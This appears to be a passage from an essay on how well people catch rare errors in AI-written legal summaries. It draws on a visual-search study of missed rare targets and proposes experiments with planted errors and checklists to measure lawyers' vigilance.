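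A check helps only if the reader notices the error, and people tend to miss rare ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If lawyers checked summaries like this, a better model would help less than its error rate suggests. Suppose the share of faulty summaries falls from 10% to 1%, but readers miss 30% of the faulty ones instead of 16%. The share of all summaries with an undetected error then falls from 1.6% to 0.3%, roughly fivefold instead of tenfold. Looking at pictures is very different from reading law, so these miss rates may not apply, but the same tendency seems likely.

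The legal evidence is much weaker. Heddaya and colleagues did not plant any errors, so they could not measure how many their students missed. Elden's accountants still defended their summaries after a complaint from HMRC and then a written explanation from a judge. They had an interest in doing so, so it is hard to tell whether they did not see the errors or did not want to admit them.

Researchers could measure lawyers' vigilance by planting errors in summaries and varying how many of the summaries contain one. They could also compare ordinary reading with using a checklist of every name, date and figure. Lawyers using the checklist should catch more errors, because they would look up every detail whether or not it seemed suspicious.
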